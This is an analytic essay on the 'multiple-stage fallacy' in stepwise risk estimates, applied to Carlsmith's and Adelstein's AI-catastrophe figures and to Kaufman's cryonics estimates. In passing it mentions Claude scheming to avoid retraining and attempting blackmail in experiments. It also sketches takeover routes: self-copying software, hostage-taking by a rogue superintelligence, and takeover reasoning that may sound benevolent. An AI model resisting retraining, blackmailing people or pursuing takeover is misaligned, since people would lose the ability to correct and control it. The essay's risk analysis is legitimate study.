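| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

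The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, and the last three a much lower one. Their May medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his figure, and those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. Compression toward 50% can't explain the low medians for the last three premises, because all three are below 50% and undoing compression would lower them further. The superforecasters also didn't cluster around the middle of the scale. When they worked alone, nearly a third of their 125 answers were at most 5% or at least 95%.

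The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on values. Carlsmith considers it largely philosophical and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the May product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The larger disagreement is about whether people would stop dangerous systems in time.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he acknowledged that if higher numbers from them would have led him to raise his estimate, he should lower it at least a little.

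### Multiplying medians

In the May figures, the stated total is five times the product. That gap could arise even if every superforecaster had multiplied correctly, though it looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises.

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Second person | 10% | 80% | 8% |
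| Third person | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 1%, but the median of the three products is 8%. The first two people each doubt a different premise, so the medians are low for both premises, a view only the third person holds. If the third person instead gave both premises 80%, the medians would multiply to 64%, while the median of the products would still be 8%. Multiplying medians can therefore give a result that is too low or too high.

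When the superforecasters worked alone, the product of their medians was wrong in the other direction. It was 0.9%, but multiplying each person's own answers and then taking the median gives only 0.14%. By May, the product of the medians had gone from above the stated total to below it. Neither gap shows whether an individual forecaster's steps disagreed with that forecaster's overall view.

### Estimates that skip the steps

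Good Judgment also asked a question that didn't use the six premises: if AGI exists by 2070, what is the chance that loss of control of it will cause human extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's potential, by 2200? The median answer in May was 6%. The median probability of AGI existing by 2070 was 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, subject to the same warning about medians.

This is more than the 1% total for Carlsmith's scenario, but it covers an extra 130 years. The two sets of questions also concern different technologies. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the AI systems in Carlsmith's report would be feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ enough for both numbers to be possible, but questioned whether they justify so large a gap. Splitting the question into steps may have lowered the 1% estimate, but this comparison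 provides little evidence that it did.

Superforecasters also gave low estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070 falls between these figures, although killing a tenth of humanity is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. Their scepticism about AI risk therefore does not seem to depend on multiplying six probabilities. It may still be mistaken. One participant said that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged with the arguments in any depth.

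### Asking forecasters about the fallacy

The superforecasters' questionnaire included a question that the earlier reviewers had not seen. It described the worry that using many premises biases estimates downwards, through poor conditioning or reluctance to give extreme probabilities. It then asked whether the product of the forecaster's probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

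This was a good question, but it came at the end, after the forecasters had considered each premise in turn and given a total. Their "direct" estimate therefore could not be independent of the steps. They also learned from the question's wording which bias to look for.

For 13 of the 21, the stated total matches the product of their own answers, apart from rounding. Three gave totals above the product, and one gave a lower total, 12% against 16%. The other four can't be classified because they left a gap, gave a range or two alternatives, or gave two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged. As with the earlier reviewers, a match may mean only that the person got the total by multiplying.

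The two largest mismatches may instead come from reading the later questions as asking for the overall chance of each event, not its chance given the earlier premises. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. Each total equals that person's answer for disempowerment. The first person's last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, which make sense as overall chances and fit a total of 5%.

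The same misreading could go unnoticed when a forecaster does multiply the probabilities. One superforecaster gave the last premise 0.1% and stated a total of 0.000009%. Taken literally, the 0.1% means this person was 99.9% sure that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe. That is a possible view, but if the forecaster meant 0.1% as the overall chance of catastrophe, the stated total is about 11,000 times too low. In his summary of the earlier reviews, Carlsmith notes that an anonymous computer scientist may have misinterpreted the same premise. Evidently, respondents can get a conditional probability wrong because they lose track of what the question assumes, and not only because they fail to imagine a surprising future.

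### Averages and medians of uncertain risks

Summarising such different answers in one number also requires choosing between the median and the mean. The median of the superforecasters' individual products was 0.14%, but the mean was 1.5%, about ten times as high, because three people accounted for 90% of the sum. The mean and median also differ in this way when one person is unsure what probability to give each step.

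In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, replaced the single probability for each step with a range of possible values, each with its own weight. Bates gave a headline risk of 1.6% but argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to stress that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

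Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 20% or 90%, and a forecaster thinks the two values are equally likely. If the values vary independently, the mean of their product is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%, but the median is only 0.6%. The risk is below the mean in 57 of the 64 possible combinations. The other seven, in which at least five steps have the high value, contribute 70% of the mean.

The forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the mean of the distribution. A patient who has a 90% chance of a harmless illness and a 10% chance of one that kills half its victims faces a 5% risk of death, even though the most likely diagnosis carries no risk. Similarly, the overall risk can be far above 3% even if there is a better-than-even chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates's distribution is more useful for deciding what to study. One recommendation was to spend more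 on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which makes sense whatever the average risk is.

Part of the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk* concerned the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it for two forecasts, one converts them to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50% it gives 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%. One commenter defended it as a good default, with exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally competent people. Another asked what could justify using it to average over possible worlds. That use is hard to justify, because a forecaster who bet at the resulting odds would expect to lose money. For the 64 combinations above, it gives 0.6%, close to the median, because the few dangerous worlds have much less influence on it than on the ordinary mean.

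Forecasters who use ranges also still need to account for causes that the steps share. If the probabilities of the six steps in the example move together, so that all are 20% or all are 90%, the mean rises from 2.8% to 27%, although the forecaster's uncertainty about each step is unchanged. Someone who chooses the ranges carefully but varies them independently therefore still makes one of the mistakes Yudkowsky described.

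If the list omits a route to catastrophe, the estimate will also be wrong, however wide its ranges. One critic argued that accounting for uncertainty about the model's structure would probably raise the estimate. Bates agreed that the risk of something bad happening because of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, but was not sure that a better model would raise the estimate for this particular catastrophe.

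### What a proper test would need

The randomised comparison of direct and stepwise answers described earlier would also work for questions about AI catastrophe. It would show whether the steps lower estimates, though not which estimates are more accurate. Both groups would need the same definition of the outcome and the same deadline. The direct group should answer before seeing any premises, and the researchers should multiply the stepwise group's probabilities for them. Each conditional question should restate what it assumes, and forecasters should confirm that they answered on that assumption.

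The groups would have to be large because people disagree so much about AI. Among the superforecasters who worked alone, excluding one whose product was zero, individual products typically differed from their geometric mean by a factor of about 70. With that much variation, each group would need roughly 120 people for a threefold effect of the format to reach twice its standard error. A tenfold effect would require about 27 people per group. Good Judgment's first round had 21 people, all answering in the same format.

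## The charge against moderate estimates of AI risk

Since 2025, writers who think AI is likely to kill everyone have used the multiple-stage fallacy to explain why careful people give low numbers. Yudkowsky revived the charge against Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it against the 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. Both argue that the method is biased and that particular steps are wrong. These claims need different evidence, since a biased method can still give a correct number, and a step can be wrong even when the method is unbiased.

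### Yudkowsky on the moderates

In 2025, in an online discussion about whether moderates or radicals think more clearly about AI safety, Yudkowsky asked how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that, in his view, even other people could now see were crazy. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate. The other was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher. It estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution, and gave a median arrival date of 2050.

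Yudkowsky thought moderates held views that sounded reasonable to one another, and that people who followed the evidence wherever it led ended up outside the group. He added that some extremists are simply wrong. This social explanation competes with the multiple-stage fallacy. If the format lowered Carlsmith's estimate, he would have given a higher one without it, but if he chose 5% because it sounded reasonable, he would have reached it with any number of stages. His three-premise version also came to about 5%, which fits the social explanation better than the fallacy, but fits equally well with Carlsmith believing that the risk was about 5%.

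Yudkowsky also described the estimate as involving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". A reader told him this was false. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, which his report defines as advanced, planning and strategically aware. People can build something without a strong incentive, and many AI agents would not meet that definition. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and said he had been posting from his phone.

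The premise Yudkowsky picked also has little effect on the result. Raising it from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The reader who corrected Yudkowsky still agreed that the report commits the fallacy, arguing that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith had considered this omitted route, but he and the reader disagree about how much risk it adds.

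### The early premises in late 2026

The AI of late 2026 is relevant mainly to Carlsmith's first two premises, that people can build APS systems affordably and that there are strong incentives to do so. The physics calculations described earlier suggest that AI is close to outperforming the best humans at parts of scientific research, and agents that complete freelance projects can evidently make and carry out plans.

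Strategic awareness is harder to judge. In early 2026 Harms thought language models were not very strategic or aware of their situation, though he said this was changing rapidly. He cited a case of Anthropic's model Claude scheming to avoid retraining. But in later comments on *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he accepted that confusion could easily explain other alarming results, including Claude's attempts at blackmail in experiments.

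One participant in the 2025 discussion couldn't imagine a definition of the incentives premise that companies weren't already meeting, and offered to bet on it. The suggested test was spending of over $1 billion a year. The reader who had corrected Yudkowsky gave the premise a probability of 90%, or perhaps 95%. This reader thought people would very likely already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, but saw some chance that a different design would be more competitive by the time anyone could build an APS system.

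If both premises were certain, Carlsmith's other four numbers would give 9.9%, almost double his original figure. If both came true, that would also be some evidence for Soares, who gave this an 85% chance, compared with Carlsmith's 52%. A reader who had thought the two men equally credible should then favour Soares by about 1.6 to 1, a small shift compared with the more than tenfold difference between their overall estimates.

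The other premises, which account for most of the disagreement, are still unresolved. No AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. In 2026, a world heading for catastrophe in the 2040s might look much like one that will avoid it. Carlsmith's 5% therefore has not been tested as a forecast, even if the probabilities he gave his early premises now look too low.

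### What counts as obvious in hindsight

Other participants in the 2025 discussion questioned whether Yudkowsky could fairly call the errors obvious. One argued that hindsight bias makes such a claim worthless as evidence. This participant said that people deserve credit for correct predictions made in advance, but that anyone who calls an answer obvious should show that it is obvious before it is known. Otherwise, readers who had found the question confusing may believe they knew the answer all along.

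Another participant compared the reports to a published proof that a counterexample later overturns. Mathematicians go back, find the faulty line, and see that a careful reader could have caught it at the time. They learn about their own reasoning as well as the theorem, and this participant thought Yudkowsky was offering a similar lesson.

The comparison suits Cotra's report better than Carlsmith's, because rapid progress in AI is evidence about arrival dates. But a critic noted that Cotra had given roughly a 25% chance of arrival by 2040, so quoting only the median hides how uncertain she was. There is no counterexample yet to Carlsmith's 5%. In the critics' favour, Soares made the methodological objection in 2021, before anyone could accuse him of hindsight.

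### Whether the 5% steered grants

In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Carlsmith's report "enacted a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" to reach its estimate of about 5%. He also broadened the charge, writing that badly reasoned beliefs of this sort had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative and would affect his institute's chances of a grant.

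He had been saying this in private, felt guilty that nobody had been able to answer, and asked people who knew better to contradict him. But he demanded evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff could voice other opinions would not be enough.

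Several replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disputed the link to funding. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of the organisation's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. Another said that most of the AI safety money had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. This commenter had thought Carlsmith's report "silly at the time", and believed that most people working on such grants also put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. A third doubted that the report had been particularly influential inside Open Philanthropy.

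The commenters argued that donors can do more good in the dangerous scenarios. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be dangerous has good reason to spend the whole safety budget on preparing for that case, because the money achieves little if AI turns out to be safe anyway. A low estimate can still affect which work gets funded. Yudkowsky replied that telling researchers the danger is probably distant and survivable, but worth a few papers just in case, tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. He also suspected that researchers knew what their funder wanted to hear. The commenter with inside knowledge had seen Open Philanthropy staff refuse to tell grantees what they believed, for fear of influencing them.

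Some evidence supported Yudkowsky. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving his institute between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. That suggests that concern for reputation affected a grant, but not that a 5% estimate affected one. Carlsmith had raised his figure to more than 10% by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. This doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, which was about control of money, but his main example of a low estimate was no longer in the range he was complaining about.

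The effect of Carlsmith's estimate on grants doesn't show whether his method was biased, because funders can follow or ignore an estimate whether or not it is sound.

### Five chances of escape

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, published his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The title states the book's thesis, and "it" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated the probability that each would do so if the earlier ones had failed. The last column shows how the final figure would change if he halved the probability of prevention in that row and left the others alone.

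| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance | Risk remaining | Final figure if this chance is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% | 5.6% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

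Any single change at most roughly doubles the result, but halving all five chances raises it to 25%. Someone who is too hopeful about everything for the same reason could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

Adelstein was alarmed by his own estimate. He called a 2.6% chance of losing the world insane and urged readers to consider working on alignment. On the multiple-stage fallacy, he agreed that enough stages, each judged with false modesty, can make almost anything look improbable, but replied that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. His main defence was that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He argued that a Trump who had passed three of Silver's stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas even misaligned agents and an absence of warnings would not make everyone's death close to certain.

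### Harms on the method

Harms answered that people can tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier stages without doing it properly. His best evidence is that several of the reasons for optimism in Adelstein's third stage, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, resemble the reasons given in the second. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed, so those reasons should count for much less there. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes it harder to use the same argument twice.

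The size of this error depends on how much of the second 70% came from repeated arguments. If the chance of success at the third stage were 30% instead of 70%, the final figure would be 6%. This is a real objection to the method, because it applies even to someone who shares all of Adelstein's views about how training works.

Harms also objected to Adelstein's remark that, on "the outside view", many of the steps are uncertain. Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how similar claims usually turn out, rather than by its details. Harms's example of a 99% chance of survival each year, which compounds to a 63% chance of extinction over a century, was a response to this remark. A forecaster has no record of similar worlds from which to estimate the odds for a distant year. The example also shows that the fallacy can make a forecast too pessimistic, since the probabilities being multiplied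 are chances of survival.

Adelstein made the remark to explain why he didn't defer more to people he respects, such as the researcher Carl Shulman, whose estimate he gives as 20%. He asked himself whether he could be confident, at odds of 10 to 1, that Shulman's figure was unreasonable. If those odds are right, and Adelstein otherwise trusts his own 2.6%, the combined estimate is 4.2%. He would still need this adjustment even though the individual steps are uncertain, because Shulman presumably knows that too.

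Harms's third complaint was that Adelstein had left out some routes to catastrophe. Besides deliberate misuse, which Adelstein had estimated separately, Harms mentioned that a single rogue superintelligence might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if most others were aligned. He also suggested that people might gradually lose control by handing over more and more to AI to keep up with competitors. He did not assign a probability to either scenario.

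He said that Adelstein fell into all three parts of the fallacy, but the charge of compression is the least convincing. Adelstein's numbers, stated as chances of things going wrong, are 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. If Adelstein had compressed them by moving each a fifth of the way towards 50%, undoing the shift would lower the total to about 2.1%, because the falls in the three low numbers would outweigh the rises in the two high ones. Compression could have made his estimate too low only if alignment is much harder than he thinks, which is a disagreement about AI.

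People can also reach a low estimate without breaking the risk into stages. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed to a large survey of AI experts in which the median estimate was 5%. Harms replied that this was still about twice Adelstein's 2.6%. But 5% is much closer to Adelstein's estimate than to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Harms on the steps

Much of the critique does not depend on Adelstein's multiplication of probabilities. By "ordinary training" he meant mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Adelstein thinks that rewarding good behaviour in enough situations will probably produce a well-behaved AI, and points out that today's models are mostly friendly. Harms thinks they look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. He argues that RLHF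 teaches a model to please its raters, so a model rated by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

Another commenter objected that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and that leading companies had moved beyond the simple version Harms attacked. Harms conceded that he had missed this and added a note that much of the section might not work. Another reader thought Adelstein's wording was unclear enough to justify the original criticism.

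The two also interpret the absence of warning signs differently. Adelstein argues that if ordinary training produced dangerous goals, models' written reasoning would already include thoughts of a takeover, and it doesn't. Harms does not expect such thoughts yet, because training doesn't reward them and current models have little capacity for strategy. When they appear, he expects them to sound benevolent, for example as a wish to reach more people to help them.

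Harms found the fourth stage the weakest. He wrote that a near miss would save humanity only if an AI was frightening and people noticed, united against it, won, and then banned the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own observation that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Using one in three instead of 60% would raise the final figure to 4.3%, or to about 10% if the third stage also fell to 30%.

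This is itself a stepwise estimate, so the same objections apply. A disaster frightening enough to unite governments would also make them more willing to enforce a ban, so the five steps share a cause. A temporary shutdown might be enough if it gave researchers time to solve alignment. Harms may still be right that 60% is too high. Adelstein told him that the first murder by an AI might be enough warning, which seems optimistic. Harms thought governments were more likely to close civilian projects and race each other with state-controlled ones.

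On the last stage, Adelstein had argued that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially without a body. Harms replied that software can copy itself, pilot machines and earn money for whatever it needs. Adelstein later learned that a powerful model could probably run on a personal computer, and in January 2026 he cut the chance that AI would prove incapable from 30% to 20%. That raised his overall estimate of the risk from 2.3% to 2.6%.

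### What the 2.6% is a probability of

Part of the dispute comes from comparing different quantities. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while Adelstein's 2.6% also accounts for the chance that nobody does, or that people shut AI down in time. Harms argued that probability assigned to a ban should count as agreement with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which calls for one. If people build superintelligence and have no way of shutting it down, Adelstein's numbers imply a 7.2% chance of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). That is above 5%, the level below which Harms would call someone overconfident or uninformed, but still far from the book's conclusion.

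Harms proposed replacing the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, the result might be fine. Bans and warnings would fall under the first stage and everything about alignment under the second, which should reduce double counting. But two stages aren't neutral either, since answering 50% to every question gives a 25% risk of catastrophe with two stages and 3.1% with five.

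The argument continued when Adelstein debated Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast about AI risk, Doom Debates. The description of the episode, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), lists the multiple-stage fallacy among Shapira's objections. In a comment on Harms's essay shortly after the recording, Shapira wrote that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but hadn't been able to pin down, as Harms had, what was wrong with the stages. Shapira kept his own estimate of 50%, but according to Doom Debates, the two agreed that a global pause in AI development might be necessary.

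## Whether the charge can be made against any stepwise argument

Shapira warned Adelstein about the multiple-stage fallacy but could not say what was wrong with Adelstein's stages. A critic can give the same kind of warning about any stepwise estimate, good or bad, because every such estimate has stages. An objection that works equally well against true and false conclusions is called a fully general counterargument. The entry for *fully general counterargument* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, warns that knowing about cognitive biases can give people such objections.

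An objection of this kind carries no information. Hearing an objection should multiply one's odds that an estimate is wrong by

P(objection is available | estimate is wrong) / P(objection is available | estimate is right)

A critic can point out that a stepwise estimate has stages whether the estimate is right or wrong. The probability of being able to do so is 1 in both cases, so the observation should not change the odds that the estimate is right. Showing that the fifth number ignores what the first four steps would reveal should lower those odds, because a careful estimate is less likely to have that flaw.

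Yudkowsky gave an example of the danger in 2007. He had told an acquaintance that skilled arguers can become good at defending mistaken beliefs. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the acquaintance accused him of being a skilled arguer, without pointing to a flaw in what he said. *List of Fully General Counterarguments* includes a similar complaint about clever opponents, and notes that people may use such arguments without realising it.

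Arbital makes much the same complaint about stepwise estimates themselves. It says the alleged problem is that almost any proposition, "including things that actually happen", can be broken into steps and given a low probability.

### The charge as an argument with premises

Without any further detail, the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy amounts to this:

1. Stepwise estimates tend to come out too low.
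2. This is a stepwise estimate.
3. So this estimate is probably too low, and its author should raise it.

This reasoning is sound if the tendency is real. Someone who knows that a bathroom scale reads two kilograms light should add two kilograms to every reading, even without knowing the cause of the error.

Nobody has calibrated stepwise estimates the way one can calibrate a scale. In the marble experiments, multiplying people's answers gave a figure that was too low when the steps were likely and too high when they were unlikely. Few published stepwise forecasts of one-off events have known outcomes yet. Even a writer who defends the charge in a forum essay admits to having often read that such estimates are too low in practice, but not having seen good evidence for it.

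There is better support for the narrower claim that stepwise estimates come out too low when the steps really are likely, or when they share a cause that the author has overlooked. A critic who relies on this claim has to show that one of these conditions holds for the estimate in question, which requires an argument about its subject, whether that is elections, cryonics or AI.

A critic who makes the charge also hasn't shown how far the estimate should be raised. If Carlsmith had raised the probabilities of his premises until their product was 10%, a critic could have made the same charge again, because the estimate would still have been a product of six probabilities. And if an author has already corrected for the bias, as Carlsmith tried to do, a second correction would make the estimate too high.

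One reader of the forum essay tried to supply the missing evidence with a calculation, perhaps as a joke. Suppose a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six probabilities. Later ones are harder, so the chances for the other five are 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. These multiply to 8%, so the reader concluded that a six-step estimate is at least 90% likely to be a severe underestimate. But this calculation is itself a six-step estimate, with the same faults it was meant to expose. A forecaster who has judged five hard steps well is probably skilled, and so has a better than even chance on the sixth. The calculation also ignores the possibility that overestimating one step makes up for underestimating another.

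### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

The first dispute over whether the charge was fair concerned Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. He was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics. People he knew through LessWrong put the chance of revival at 1 in 2, while someone else put it below one in a million. Neither side had given him reasons, so he made his own estimate. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) lists 31 ways the plan could fail, from a mistake in the paperwork to simulations being too expensive to run, and gives each a probability. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for certain revival, so $300 was worth paying if the chance was at least 1 in 33.

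Kaufman asked readers to tell him which numbers were wrong, and one did so within a day. Kaufman had put the chance that the company would let his body thaw by mistake at 40%. The reader pointed out that a large frozen mass warms slowly, so storage doesn't have to work perfectly all the time. Kaufman cut the figure to 5%, which by itself raised his final estimate by almost 60%.

A year later he tried a shorter list of 24 steps on five other people during a bus ride, explaining that each answer should assume success at all the earlier steps. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives the results, which ranged from a 65% chance of revival to 1 in 1,500. To reach 65%, the most optimistic passenger must have given the steps an average chance of about 98%. Answering 50% every time would have produced 1 in 17 million. A long list evidently doesn't lead everyone to a tiny estimate, although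 these six people are a small and unusual group.

The passengers disagreed with Kaufman most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. They put the chance of failure at this step at between 0% and 60%, while Kaufman put it at 95%. He had become more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's argument that freezing distorts the membranes where brain cells meet, and so destroys information about how strongly the cells are connected.

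Yudkowsky made two objections in the forum discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*. He called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", because people assign more total probability to failure when they see it divided into smaller categories. He wrote that he could make success sound almost certain by listing many routes to revival and lumping the failures together, but that he didn't "because I don't lie". He also objected that the neuroscientist had misunderstood what it would take to destroy a mind. In his view, damage is final only if it would leave two different minds as indistinguishable arrangements of molecules, and some future technology might repair anything less.

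The complaint about unpacking applies to any long list of failures, but the objection about the neuroscientist applies to one number, which other readers could and did argue about. Some replied that the neuroscientist had plainly said the information itself would be lost, and others that this claim was outside his or her expertise. If Yudkowsky had persuaded Kaufman to cut the chance of failure at that step from 95% to 35%, the figure one passenger gave, his estimate of success would have risen 13-fold.

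In 2016, however, Yudkowsky returned to the general complaint. He called the 2011 page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that the page ignored conditioning and alternative routes at great length and invited compression as much as possible. He didn't say which of the page's 31 numbers was wrong.

Kaufman had already answered the first of these complaints in his footnote on conditioning, and he had applied the rule even where it looked odd. In *Cryonics Probabilties*, a spreadsheet where he collected estimates, he gave a 40% chance that all cryonics companies would fail but only a 10% chance that his own would. A reader asked how one company's failure could be less likely than the failure of all of them. The 10% covered only futures in which at least one company survived.

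Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post thought he had used the label in place of an argument. One wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to think having multiple stages was enough to condemn the estimate. Another called the post "criticism-by-insinuation" and said that none of the alleged errors was obvious. This commenter thought Kaufman had allowed too much for unspecified problems, but wasn't sure Yudkowsky counted that among the errors. A third at first thought the unsupported attack and the name were separate problems, but came to think that calling something a fallacy makes it easier to attack an example without explaining what is wrong with it.

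People who show their reasoning are the main targets of such attacks. Those who told Kaufman "1 in 2" gave no stages, so nobody could accuse them of the fallacy, even though their estimate also had implications for every step on his list.

### How much better conditioning could change

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to condition on a run of surprising successes. It is even harder with about 30 steps, because 30 steps form 435 pairs and a shared cause may link more than two steps. The commenter who had suggested a booming cryonics industry as a shared cause doubted that Kaufman could have allowed for all such causes, but added that this didn't make him "horrendously wrong".

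The forum essay that defends the charge explains why even a conscientious forecaster might fail. A trader who loses money by betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even if each bet had a different rationale. The losses suggest that market prices reflect something the trader has missed, though they don't teach the trader a better way to value Boeing. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines cryonics passing ten hard steps should start to trust the optimists about the eleventh, even without knowing what they had understood better, and that trust is difficult to turn into a number.

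We can still put a limit on how much this matters. One column of Kaufman's spreadsheet uses the same 24 steps he used on the bus and gives a 1 in 2,500 chance of revival. The table shows how that figure changes when only one part of the list is changed.

| Change | Chance of revival |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,500 |
| Chance that freezing preserves enough of the brain rises from 5% to 65% | 1 in 190 |
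| The last ten steps, from reading the brain to running a simulation, become certain | 1 in 140 |
| All 16 steps after the preservation step become certain | 1 in 30 |

Perfect conditioning would not make the later steps certain, so the last two rows exaggerate its effect. Even with that exaggeration, the estimate only just passes the 1 in 33 that would have persuaded Kaufman to sign up. The commenter was probably right that Kaufman's estimate was too low, perhaps several times too low, but better conditioning on the later steps could hardly have changed his decision unless he was also more hopeful about preservation. With the preservation step at 65% and the last ten steps certain, the chance would be about 1 in 11.

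Compression is a less plausible explanation for this column. Kaufman gave 14 of the 24 steps at least a 90% chance of going right, and one of them 100%. His number is low mainly because he gave one step a 5% chance and several others about 40% to 60%.

### The "multiple stage fallacy fallacy"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken idea that the chain rule of probability is false. Someone who skips the steps and gives an outcome a 40% chance is still committed to conditional probabilities for those steps, which multiply to the chance that all of them happen.

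Byrnes thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified real mistakes, which he described as treating optional stages as required and failing to update on the earlier ones. He complained that many people on LessWrong had skipped the explanation and remembered the name. The replies around his comment suggest that readers do understand the name differently. One reader had been suspicious of the whole idea until someone explained it as reluctance to give extreme probabilities, a mistake that Byrnes's description leaves out. Another thought that treating connected events as independent was the larger problem. An author accused of the fallacy may therefore have to guess which mistake the critic means.

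This uncertainty also affects Arbital's stronger claim, that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" because even Silver failed with it. If the problem is an unnecessary stage, the author can remove it, and if it is poor conditioning, the author can merge stages that share a cause. Only severe compression that no author can correct would justify giving up on long lists, and the passenger who averaged 98% over 24 steps shows that not everyone compresses their estimates this way.

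### Turning the charge on pessimists

Byrnes was commenting on a dialogue by Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, in which an optimist named Simplicia accuses a pessimist named Doomimir of the fallacy. Doomimir argues that methods for controlling weak AI will fail once AI becomes stronger than humans, when mistakes will be fatal and people can no longer correct them. If two dozen things change during that transition, people may anticipate most of them, but some of their solutions won't work the first time.

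Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose humanity's solutions have a 90% chance of all working, but a sceptic splits that success into 24 parts and gets people to assign 95% to each. If they treat the parts as independent, the product is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. To reach the correct 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. Doomimir calls the question stupid, and Simplicia asks the audience instead.

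In this version, the charge lowers the estimated risk from AI, because Doomimir in effect multiplies the steps towards survival. It raised the estimate when it was made against Carlsmith, who multiplied the steps towards catastrophe. Harms gave a similar warning with his example of surviving one year at a time. The charge alone is therefore no evidence about AI, because it always favours the outcome whose steps somebody has multiplied.

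Simplicia does offer something more specific, a possible shared cause. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that carry over to new situations, so a training method that handles one change well may handle the others too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the method carries over well, in which case each solution works with probability 99.9%, and a 20% chance that it carries over badly, in which case each works with probability 75%. Each solution still has about a 95% chance on its own, but the chance that all 24 work is now

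0.8 × 0.999²⁴ + 0.2 × 0.75²⁴ = 0.78

or 78% instead of 29%. Doomimir could reply that 80% is far too high, and then they would be arguing about machine learning.

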